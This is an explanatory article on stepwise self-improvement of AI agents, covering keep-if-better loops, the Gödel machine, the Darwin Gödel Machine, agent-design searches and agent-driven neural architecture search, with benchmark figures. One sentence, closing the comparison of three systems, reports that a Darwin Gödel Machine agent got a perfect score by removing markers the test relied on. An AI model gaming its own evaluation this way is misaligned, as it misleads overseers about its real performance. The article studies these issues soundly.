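# Stepwise self-improvement of AI systems: adding, testing and keeping one change at a time

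## What is stepwise self-improvement?

Stepwise self-improvement is a method of developing AI systems in which a program makes one change to a system, measures whether the system got better, and keeps the change only if it did. It then repeats the procedure from the version it has kept. Engineers have long tuned software this way by hand. More recently, AI agents have started doing this work. A language model proposes the change, writes the code for it and starts the test, and the system being improved may be the agent itself.

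Here, an agent is a language model that pursues a goal by acting (running commands, editing files) and looking at what happened. The model alone only turns text into more text. The prompts, tools, memory, checks and control code around it that make it an agent are together called the harness.

### The loop

Suppose a hypothetical agent fixes software bugs. Its developers test it on 100 old bugs, each with an automatic check that shows whether a fix works, and it fixes 40. That score is the baseline, the measured performance of the current version, and every proposed change has to beat it.

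The improver is the part of the loop that proposes and makes changes. Here it is a second language model with instructions to read the failures and suggest one new feature. It suggests a memory, a file in which the agent notes what it has learned about each codebase, and writes the code. The result is a candidate, a new version that contains the change but has not yet been accepted or rejected. The candidate attempts the same 100 bugs and fixes 46. The keep rule, which turns test results into a decision, is to keep any candidate that fixes more bugs than the baseline. So the memory stays, and the baseline is now 46.

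In the next round, the improver adds a planning step, in which the agent writes out its plan before editing any code. This candidate fixes 43 bugs, which is more than the original agent fixed but fewer than the current version's 46, so the loop discards it. The improver then adds a self-check, in which the agent rereads its edit and runs the program once more before submitting. The score rises to 52, so the loop keeps the self-check.

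The agent may not really be 12 bugs in a hundred better. Its score on those 100 bugs is the development score, which the loop used to choose between candidates, so some of the rise may come from choosing changes that happened to suit those particular bugs. A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in proposing or choosing changes. If the original agent fixes 41 of 100 other bugs and the final one fixes 49, the improvement is real but smaller, at 8 bugs instead of 12. The new bugs count as held out only until someone acts on the results. If the developers use those scores to pick which version to release, the bugs become development tasks too.

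Real loops differ in who proposes the changes, how they reuse earlier versions and what feedback determines which changes stay, as *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) notes in its survey of such methods. One of the simplest examples is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. According to the blog post *karpathy/autoresearch*, each candidate trains for exactly five minutes, and the loop then measures how well the model predicts text set aside for validation. The loop keeps the edit if the predictions improved and otherwise restores the old code. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

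### What a loop can change

The changes to the bug-fixing agent all altered its harness and left its language model the same. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the set of numerical parameters the model learned in training and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. A harness change alters only Σ, and is usually quick to make and easy to undo.

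A loop can also change θ, by altering the architecture of the network (how its layers are built and connected) or the code that trains it. Testing each candidate then requires a training run, and it becomes less obvious what the loop has kept. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a loop that proposes a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments to the parameters at each step of training. The loop trains a copy of the model at this rate, and the copy is more accurate. The loop could now adopt the trained copy, or it could adopt the lower learning rate for all future training. These decisions need different evidence, because training involves chance, and a training method that is no better on average will still sometimes produce a good model.

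Finally, a loop can change the improver itself. For example, it might rewrite the improver's instructions to require a list of everything that failed in earlier rounds before any new suggestion. The agent still fixes the same number of bugs at first, so the ordinary keep rule has no basis for judging the new instructions. Their effect will show only in later candidates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary repeated updating by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is produced. The harness and the improver can overlap, though. If the bug-fixing agent also edits its own code, a better editing tool helps it with both tasks.

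A careful design prevents the improver from changing the test. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, its data and its record-keeping in a protected layer that no candidate may rewrite. Apart from any concern about cheating, this helps keep scores comparable between rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that when the judge that assigns the scores changes between rounds, the scores no longer share a scale, and a rising curve may reflect only the new judge.

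### Why one change at a time

Suppose the developers had added the memory, the planning step and the self-check all at once, and the score had risen from 40 to 49. That gain could come from a memory and a self-check that each add 6 bug fixes and a planning step that loses 3, and the developers would have shipped the planning step along with the rest. Software Mansion, a software firm, explains in its guide to autoresearch-style loops that each experiment runs in isolation so that its result remains interpretable.

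One change may be a single altered sentence in a prompt or 300 new lines of code. The test produces one result for the whole change.

The method can also miss changes that help only in combination. With the planning step added, the agent fixed 3 fewer bugs when it had no way to use its plan. A self-check that compared the finished edit against the plan might have made planning useful, but the loop had already dropped planning by the time it tried the self-check. Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but it soon becomes impractical because 3 possible changes give 8 versions of the agent and 10 give 1,024, while the stepwise loop needs only 10 tests for 10 changes. Some loops reduce the risk by keeping an archive of earlier versions, including weaker ones, that the search can return to.

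### From proof to test

An older design avoided this trap, at least in theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential statements inspired it. The idea of machines that design better machines goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", but he offered no algorithm.

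The machine starts out with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life. The searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof about that rewrite, until it has proved a statement of this form:

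u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep running the present code)

Then the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace everything, proof searcher included.

Most of the design's power comes from the right-hand side, the utility of continuing to run the present code. That code would keep searching, so this utility already accounts for any better rewrite the search would find later. A proof that switching now has the higher utility therefore also proves that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that each such rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and provided that the axioms are consistent. By contrast, the bug-fixing loop tests only whether a candidate beats the current version today, without considering which later improvements that choice rules out.

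Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must pass up some rewrites that would help, because Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must also find its proofs within the time and memory it has. He still thought the approach could work, because a proof only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either one. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time it takes to install the faster version. He also argued that proofs are possible in an uncertain world, since the axioms can include probability theory.

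Wu and colleagues agree with him about uncertainty. They say that in practice it is hard to obtain an adequate model of a complex learning system, and then the proof. To prove that the planning step helps, for example, one would need axioms that imply how a large language model will respond to its own plan, on bugs that nobody has reported yet, and no one has such axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about tools. A testing tool built for a different setup may only confuse a coding agent, even though its benefit seems obvious.

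Work on building the machine continued. In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who had published on the problem with Schmidhuber, described an actual implementation as ongoing work. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reports that no implementation existed yet.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their agent rewrites its own code, and a set of coding tasks measures the outcome. Testing is the older approach, which Schmidhuber had used in the 1990s in what he called the success-story algorithm. That program modified its own way of learning, checked from time to time whether reward had come in faster since each modification, and undid the modifications that had not brought a speed-up. He regarded the Gödel machine as the theoretically stronger successor, partly because tests are slow. A machine with a single life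 would need all of it to find out by trial how a policy performs over a lifetime.

That objection mostly does not apply to agents built on language models. Because they are software, developers can copy one, run the copy on a hundred tasks in a sealed environment and delete it without harming the original. The computing time still matters, because a loop that scores candidates by running them must run even the bad ones in full. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) tries to score code edits before they run.

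A test also establishes much less than a proof would. The Gödel machine's theorem covers the whole future, including every later rewrite that the present one makes possible, whereas a benchmark score covers only the tasks tested at one time and can be wrong. Wu and colleagues propose an intermediate standard, under which a candidate replaces the current version only with a statistical certificate. The certificates share one error allowance across the whole run, which keeps the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement below a limit chosen beforehand. This guarantee applies only to one declared score, and only if the test samples fairly from the tasks that score is meant to cover.

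### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Once tests replace proof, much depends on which claims a given test can support. This is harder to judge because "recursive self-improvement" has more than one meaning. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* applies the term to any process in which a system helps modify itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system from then on, including for further improvement. A system could meet this definition without ever getting better at improving itself. Others reserve the term for systems whose retained gains make them better at producing further gains, which is the sense that matters for claims about acceleration.

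Chen and colleagues sort the possible claims into five types and specify the evidence each needs. Their swap test compares what an earlier and a later improver produce when both start from the same system with the same budget.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The final system performs better than the initial one. | A held-out test of both, with equal resources and a grader that does not share the errors of the loop's own judge |
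| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds. | Held-out scores for the version kept at each round, on one fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the same start. | Two or more complete, independent reruns, each with its own held-out test |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one did. | A swap test, with held-out scores for the successors |
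| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow over time. | Repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost |

The invented agent's held-out scores, 41 before and 49 after, support only the claim that the product improved. The developers never ran the intermediate version, which had only the memory, on the held-out bugs, so they cannot tell whether the gain built up over the rounds or came all at once. They also ran the loop only once, and a second run might never find the self-check. The improver was the same model with the same instructions throughout, so it cannot have improved. A fixed improver can still produce a better product, accumulate gains steadily and repeat its success on every rerun, and many useful systems are of this kind.

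The claims also do not each require the ones above them. A loop may produce an overall gain every time it is rerun, even if performance drops in some rounds. An improver may get better while the agent's scores level off, because the easy bugs are gone and the remaining ones are hard. Gains can also grow from round to round with an unchanged improver, if the system happens to reach a state that is easier to improve.

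*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, further divides the claim about the improver into whether a revised improver produces better training procedures for the robot and whether it then improves itself. Similarly, in the bug-fixing loop, new instructions might lead to better features for the agent without helping to write the next set of instructions.

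## How does an agent rewrite and test its own code?

In the invented bug-fixing example, a separate model with fixed instructions proposed every change. A coding agent could make the changes itself, because its harness is also code. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes such an agent's own implementation as a recurring coding task.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent and has it produce modified copies of itself. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 model from Anthropic. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting whole files. One prompt describes the problem, where the code is and how to run the project's tests, and the model then decides each step. The system can change any of the agent's code but never retrains the model.

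The tasks come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of reported issues from open-source Python projects, and private tests check whether the agent has resolved each one. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages, most of which require the agent to write a solution in a single file.

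### One cycle

Each cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent. Every agent in the archive has a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the fraction of benchmark tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only an agent with a perfect score cannot be chosen. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the loop has rarely tried. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children that can still edit code has a weight of 0.050, so the loop is only slightly more likely to choose it than an agent that solves 20% and has no children, which has a weight of 0.047.

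Next, to diagnose a failure, the loop gives a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code, its attempted fix and the results of the private tests. The prompt asks for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and rules out anything specific to one repository. o1 writes its proposal as an issue, the format used for bug reports and feature requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. The parent then receives the job of improving itself in much the same form as any other coding task.

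This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, o1 is given the private tests, so it could in principle pass answers on to the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. Second, o1 never changes, so the agent may get better at implementing proposals, but the model that generates them does not improve. Zhang and colleagues say the agent could do the diagnosis itself, and that they chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.

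The parent then writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the candidate. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of these candidates could still edit code.

Testing happens in stages to save money. A candidate first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so giving all 60 to each of 80 candidates would cost about $28,000.

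The rule for keeping a change is much looser than in the bug-fixing example. Any candidate that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects only how often the loop builds on it later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

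### What the search kept

Six changes turned the starting agent into the best agent on SWE-bench. Together, they gave it four abilities that matter most to how it works.

**Editing part of a file.** The starting agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. A later agent added a command that replaces an exact piece of text and fails if that text is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents descend from that one. Other agents tried different ways to make finer edits, and Zhang and colleagues found that their performance varied greatly. A good idea could therefore fail the test if it was poorly implemented.

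The starting agent made one attempt and submitted whatever it had. The modified agent checks its result before submitting. If it has changed nothing, or only test files, it treats the answer as unusable, undoes any edits and tries again.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the starting agent could not continue when its record of commands and results exceeded that limit. Its descendant uses the model to summarise the older messages, keeps the latest two in full and continues working.

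**Choosing among several solutions.** The best agent makes up to three attempts at each task and runs the project's existing tests on each usable solution. Later attempts can use the earlier solutions and their test results. The agent submits the solution with the best test score. If there is a tie, it asks a model to choose.

The last of these also uses more computing time per task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, but some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

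### How much the agent improved

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks and Claude made the edits. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The bug-fixing agent's gain was also smaller on new bugs. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the original result was not due to chance.

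Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts of the method removed or simplified:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: the best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

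With a fixed improver, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain was possible without self-improvement. The other 11 points may have come from agents getting better at editing agents. Consistent with this, 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the fixed improver.

This evidence is limited, though. The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the fixed-improver run, which cost about $10,000, and only the full system had repeated runs. The two improvers also soon had different parents to work on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the improver.

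The version without an archive gained almost nothing, but that result exaggerates the value of an archive because this version always builds on the newest working agent, even when it is worse than the one before. One bad change can then hold back every later agent. The greedy version is a fairer comparison because it always builds on the best agent found so far. The full system beat it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, which is better evidence that weaker agents are worth keeping as possible parents.

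### Other models and languages

If the new features only suited one model's habits, they should stop helping when a different model runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model and leaving the harness alone:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting harness | Best harness from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
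| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, full | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this well, but the Polyglot results give little support because gains of just over one point could easily be due to chance.

The harnesses also helped on the benchmark that the search had not used. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search using only the Python tasks in Polyglot, and the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one developed on all the languages. These held-out tests make it unlikely that the agents had merely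 adapted to particular tasks, but all of the tasks involve programming.

### Two simpler designs

The fixed-improver version copies an earlier system from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), in which a "meta agent" wrote other agents. The meta agent ran on GPT-4, and the agents it wrote ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The meta agent could write only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines supplied the rest.

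In each round, the meta agent reads an archive that starts with well-known designs made by people. It describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews the design twice for novelty. The loop then scores the new agent on a set of validation questions. If errors occur, the meta agent has up to five chances to repair them. The loop then adds the agent and its score to the archive.

Hu and colleagues kept separate questions for the final test. After 30 rounds, the best agent for mathematics scored 53.4% on these, compared with 39.0% for the best human-designed agent. On visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, where the search ran for 25 rounds, the figures were 13.7% and 8.0%. The best puzzle agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had led to high scores when they first appeared, so weaker designs were useful here too. But the meta agent did not change as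 its agents improved, and Hu and colleagues left improving it to future work.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, removed this division. In their system, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier results, picks an improvement and edits its own code. They measure "best" by a utility that combines success, cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

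The cost and time terms cannot fall below zero, and the utility is halved if the agent reaches the five-minute time limit. If an agent spends $2 on a problem and finishes in 150 seconds, its utility is 0.825 if it solves the problem and 0.325 if it fails. If it spends the same amount and has a correct solution but runs out of time, its utility is 0.35, only slightly higher than for failing in 150 seconds.

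The run had 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score started at 17%, reached 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13, rose to 53% at iteration 14 and ended at 51%. The 53% is the highest of 16 scores on the same tasks, so luck may have contributed to it. Robeyns and colleagues say that the short time limit probably kept the starting score below what the model could achieve, and that much of the early gain came from editing files faster and more cheaply. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, their agent began by overwriting whole files and soon wrote itself a more precise editing tool.

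Their agent struggled to produce original ideas. A poor early suggestion, such as to focus on caching open files, often led to more suggestions of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues designed their greedy version to reproduce this approach of always building on the best agent.

The three systems differ in how much the loop can change:

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | Who set the test |
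|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | One function in each new agent | The meta agent, the framework and both models | Hu and colleagues, using public benchmarks |
| Self-improving coding agent | The agent's whole codebase, including prompts and tools | The models, the utility formula and the rule for choosing the next improver | Robeyns and colleagues, using two public benchmarks and two that the agent built at their request |
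| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's whole codebase, including prompts and tools | The models, the diagnosis step, the choice of parents and the archive's entry rule | Zhang and colleagues, using public benchmarks |

In all three cases, people decided what counted as better. An agent that can edit its own code may still find a way around their test. In a side experiment on faked tool results, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

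### The objection that the model is frozen

None of these loops changed a language model's parameters. A natural objection is that the agent has not become more capable, and has only learned to make better use of its model's existing abilities. On this view, progress will stop once the harness makes full use of the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits their system, and Robeyns and colleagues see limits to what harness changes alone can achieve. Ren and colleagues point out that updating the model can extend a gain to many kinds of task.

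The tasks a model can complete depend on its harness, which determines what information the model receives and what actions its text can trigger. If fixing a bug takes more steps than the model can read at once, the starting agent will fail even if the model understands the bug. An agent that summarises its earlier work can finish the task with the same model. Zhang and colleagues add that a model cannot absorb some parts of a harness, such as external memory and parallel attempts, so better models will still need them on complex tasks.

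Their SWE-bench results support this reply. With the starting harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.0% and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0%. With the best harness from the search, the newer model reached 59.5%, so it had abilities that it could not use with the starting harness.

On Polyglot, the choice of model mattered more than the changes to the harness. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting harness raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the entire search had achieved with o3-mini. Using the improved harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet added only 1.3 points.

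Harness changes also did little in two other situations. On graduate-level science questions, the best agent that Hu and colleagues found scored 34.6%, compared with 31.6% for the best human design, a difference within the margin of error. They suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer, whereas in mathematics it often made slips that a better procedure could catch. In tests by Robeyns and colleagues, the model was already strong. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% on competition mathematics and 79% on science questions, while the full system that included it averaged 76% before any self-improvement. Further iterations helped little, and they suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

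The harness seems to matter most when a model has the necessary knowledge but the task takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase. Even then, some of the measured gain comes from starting with a very basic agent. The search's best agent roughly matched OpenHands, an existing open-source agent designed by people, which scored 51.0% with the same Claude model on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, the search's best agent far outperformed Aider, a coding tool whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for over a year.

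Later systems have higher reported scores than the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, from systems by Wang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Neither used the Darwin Gödel Machine's model, so the difference may come from the models rather than the harnesses.

Better models can also make a harness feature unnecessary. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did best on the visual puzzles with a complicated feedback procedure, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models work well with simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks. A loop would have to change the model itself to raise the limit that the model sets. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code, but did not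 try this because training a model takes so much computing power.

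## Can agents find better network architectures and training methods?

Testing a change to a large language model's network can take weeks of training on thousands of processors. Loops that make such changes therefore test them on small networks that train in minutes or hours. The usefulness of these tests depends largely on whether a change that helps a small network also helps a large one.

### Choosing from a menu

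Researchers had the same problem before language models could write code, and they developed neural architecture search to automate the design of a network. It has three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can try. If a network has ten positions and each can hold one of five kinds of layer, the space contains 5^10 designs, or nearly 10 million. The search method picks the next design to try. The third part is a way to estimate a design's quality without fully training it, for example by training it for only a fraction of the usual time.

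In 2016, Zoph and Le trained a neural network, called the controller, to choose designs for other networks by rewarding designs that performed well. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, credit them with first showing that such a controller could compete with human designers, although it needed a great deal of computing power. Later methods need less. Some train one big network that contains every candidate as a part, so no candidate needs its own training run. Others keep a population of designs and make small changes to the best ones.

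Li and Talwalkar found in 2019 that random search was a strong baseline for architecture search. If picking designs at random works about as well as a sophisticated method, much of the credit belongs to the people who defined the search space. They have to define a new one for each new kind of task, and the program can never find a design they left out.

### What a language model adds

A language model can write code for new kinds of layers, while older architecture searches choose from a predefined list. Jeong and colleagues studied how much this ability helps and whether it makes the older search unnecessary. Their system, AgentNAS, uses both methods.

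First, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines the data and proposes up to eight architectures at a time, along with training settings. The system trains each one for 30% of the proposed time, and the model reads the results before proposing more. After at most 160 trials, the system trains the eight most promising designs in full and keeps the best, called the seed. The model then divides the seed into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which allows about 10^18 combinations. Finally, an ordinary evolutionary search tries up to 160 of those combinations.

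Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS on 17 tasks, such as classifying images, detecting heart problems and predicting the result of a chess game from a position. It beat the best published results on 11 of them. The seed alone beat them on 10, so most of the success came before the evolutionary search began. Recall of published solutions probably doesn't explain this. The model was not told the subject of seven of the tasks and had to work from the data, and it recognised only the chess task. AgentNAS's average error on those seven was 13.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional search method on each task.

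Random search was a strong baseline here too. Within the space that the model wrote, it matched evolutionary search, and each did better on three of six tasks. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the space matters more than the search algorithm. They compare random search in their space with random search in einspace, an earlier space that builds networks from basic operations. The table gives the error rates, with the seed's own error added:

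| Task | einspace, 1,000 random designs | Model-written space, 160 random designs | Seed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 12.99% | 0.46% | 0.85% |
| CIFARTile (images) | 69.10% | 11.28% | 11.20% |
| Chesseract (chess) | 38.54% | 33.51% | 33.84% |

The model-written space's large advantage in the table is overstated, because the space consists of variations on a seed that was already good, and random search improved on that seed only slightly or not at all. A fairer test starts both methods from the same published network. In that test, the model-written space did much better on two of five tasks (on CIFARTile, its error was 22.0% and einspace's was 39.4%) and slightly worse on the other three. It used 160 trials to einspace's 500, so the model still seems to write good search spaces.

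Evolutionary search, the older method, is still useful because the model's proposals improve quickly and then level off. Jeong and colleagues explain that each proposal is close to a fresh sample, whereas evolutionary search systematically recombines parts. On several tasks, switching to evolutionary search once the proposals stopped improving worked better than asking the model for more designs.

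Their main results come from single runs, which can be misleading. On an image task called Spherical, the evolutionary search reduced the error from 45.1% to 38.7% in the reported run, but over ten runs the average error fell only from 47.4% to 45.2%. The repeated runs covered six tasks, and the search produced a statistically significant improvement on three of them.

The search also depends on which alternatives the model puts in the menu. For a task about fluid flow, three different Claude models each proposed a similar seed, but the search improved only one of them. In that case, the model had written a useful alternative for the layers that mattered most. In another, every alternative for those layers kept the same basic operation, so the search could not try a different one. Weaker models sometimes wrote alternatives that did not work.

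### Designing language models

AgentNAS worked on small tasks, with each network trained on a single graphics card. To improve the model it is built from, an AI system has to design language models. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) attempted this with two systems. In AIRA-Compose, agents work on the overall architecture, and in AIRA-Design they write the mechanisms inside it.

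The building blocks in AIRA-Compose are basic computing operations. Its final designs use two well-known kinds of layer. The attention layers of a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, give the model access to every earlier token (a word or part of a word). Mamba layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, which requires less computation for long texts.

Eleven agents explored arrangements of these operations within a 24-hour limit. They tested candidates with only millions of parameters, and the most promising designs were scaled up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures, some Transformers (AIRAformers) and the others mixtures of Transformer and Mamba layers (AIRAhybrids). At 1 billion parameters, these architectures consistently outperformed both Llama 3.2 (a Transformer that Meta released in 2024) and designs from Composer,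 an earlier search system. One AIRAformer was 2.4% more accurate than Llama 3.2, and one AIRAhybrid was 3.8% more accurate.

Llama 3.2 is not a very demanding baseline for the hybrids. People had already built hybrid models, so some of the 3.8% may come from mixing the two kinds of layer, which was not the agents' idea. A comparison with another hybrid is more informative, and Pepe and colleagues report that a different AIRAhybrid scales 23% better than Nemotron-2, a hybrid from Nvidia.

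The agents did less well when they had to invent a mechanism. In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for long texts. Their best results came within 2.3% of the human record on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text.

ASI-Arch, an earlier system, shows how this kind of search narrows many designs down to a few. Xu, Liu and colleagues applied it to linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). With standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear attention design developed by humans.

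One agent proposes a design and writes the code, with access to earlier results and to notes from about 100 research papers. Another trains the network, and a third analyses the outcome. The score that guides the search is:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge]

Loss measures how badly the network predicts text. The function σ compresses each improvement into the range from 0 to 1, so that one very large gain cannot dominate the score. The last term is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. ASI-Arch used this score on very small networks, and Xu and colleagues then tested a selection of the designs at larger sizes:

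| Parameters | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks |
| 340 million | About 150 | 105 beat the existing designs |
| 1.3 billion | 5 | All 5 beat DeltaNet, and 4 beat Mamba2 |

At the largest size, the best design averaged 52.0% on 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The best design's gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, as Xu and colleagues report, but both gains were under one percentage point. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used to guide the search and 0.29 points on six new ones.

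The comparison also favours the new designs because every network trained on the same amount of text, 15 billion tokens, even though the finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet. DeltaNet could have trained on about 21% more text in the time the fastest finalist needed, which might have closed a gap of less than a point. The finalists also needed at least 42% more memory.

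There are also reasons to doubt the score. About three-quarters of all candidates beat DeltaNet at the smallest size, so that test was not hard to pass. On the judge's scale, DeltaNet scored 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a related human design, scored 10. Yet at 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet was only slightly better than DeltaNet at predicting text and was less accurate on average.

ASI-Arch mostly reused known ideas, although it could write any design. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the parts of each design came from. It attributed 52% to the research literature, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, the original share was 6.6%. Most of these designs relied on two long-established techniques, gating (letting the network control how much information passes through each path) and convolutions.

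A more recent search, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), produced a more specific idea. Its highest-scoring design of 63 candidates, Context-First DeltaNet, builds on an existing design called GDN2, which stores what it has read in a matrix and retrieves information from it according to the query. The new design adds a vector that supplies the same background information to every query. For each new token, the network makes a prediction using the vector and matrix together. It corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix using only the remaining error. The design reportedly kept its advantage over three existing designs at about 1.3 billion parameters.

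### The simplest version of the loop

All of these systems add planners, judges or archives to the search loop, while Karpathy's autoresearch, which uses five-minute training runs, has little besides the loop.

The agent edits only one file, but it may change anything in it. That file contains the whole network, the training loop and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training). The agent must not change a second file, which prepares the data and calculates the score. A third file contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes and revises. The agent itself therefore stays the same unless that person changes it.

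The score is the number of bits per byte that the model would need to encode text it has not trained on, and lower is better. Scoring per byte allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. Most language models are scored per token, which gives worse scores to models with longer tokens, because each token is harder to predict even though the text contains fewer of them.

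Every training run has the same five-minute limit, so a change that slows training has to make up for the lost speed within that time. This applies to designs that learn more from each token but run 25% slower, as some of ASI-Arch's do. The drawback is that the loop favours whatever learns fastest at the start of training on the particular computer used.

Pepe and colleagues used autoresearch as one of their benchmarks. An agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and always built on its best result so far reached 0.968 bits per byte (lower is better), beating the best published score.

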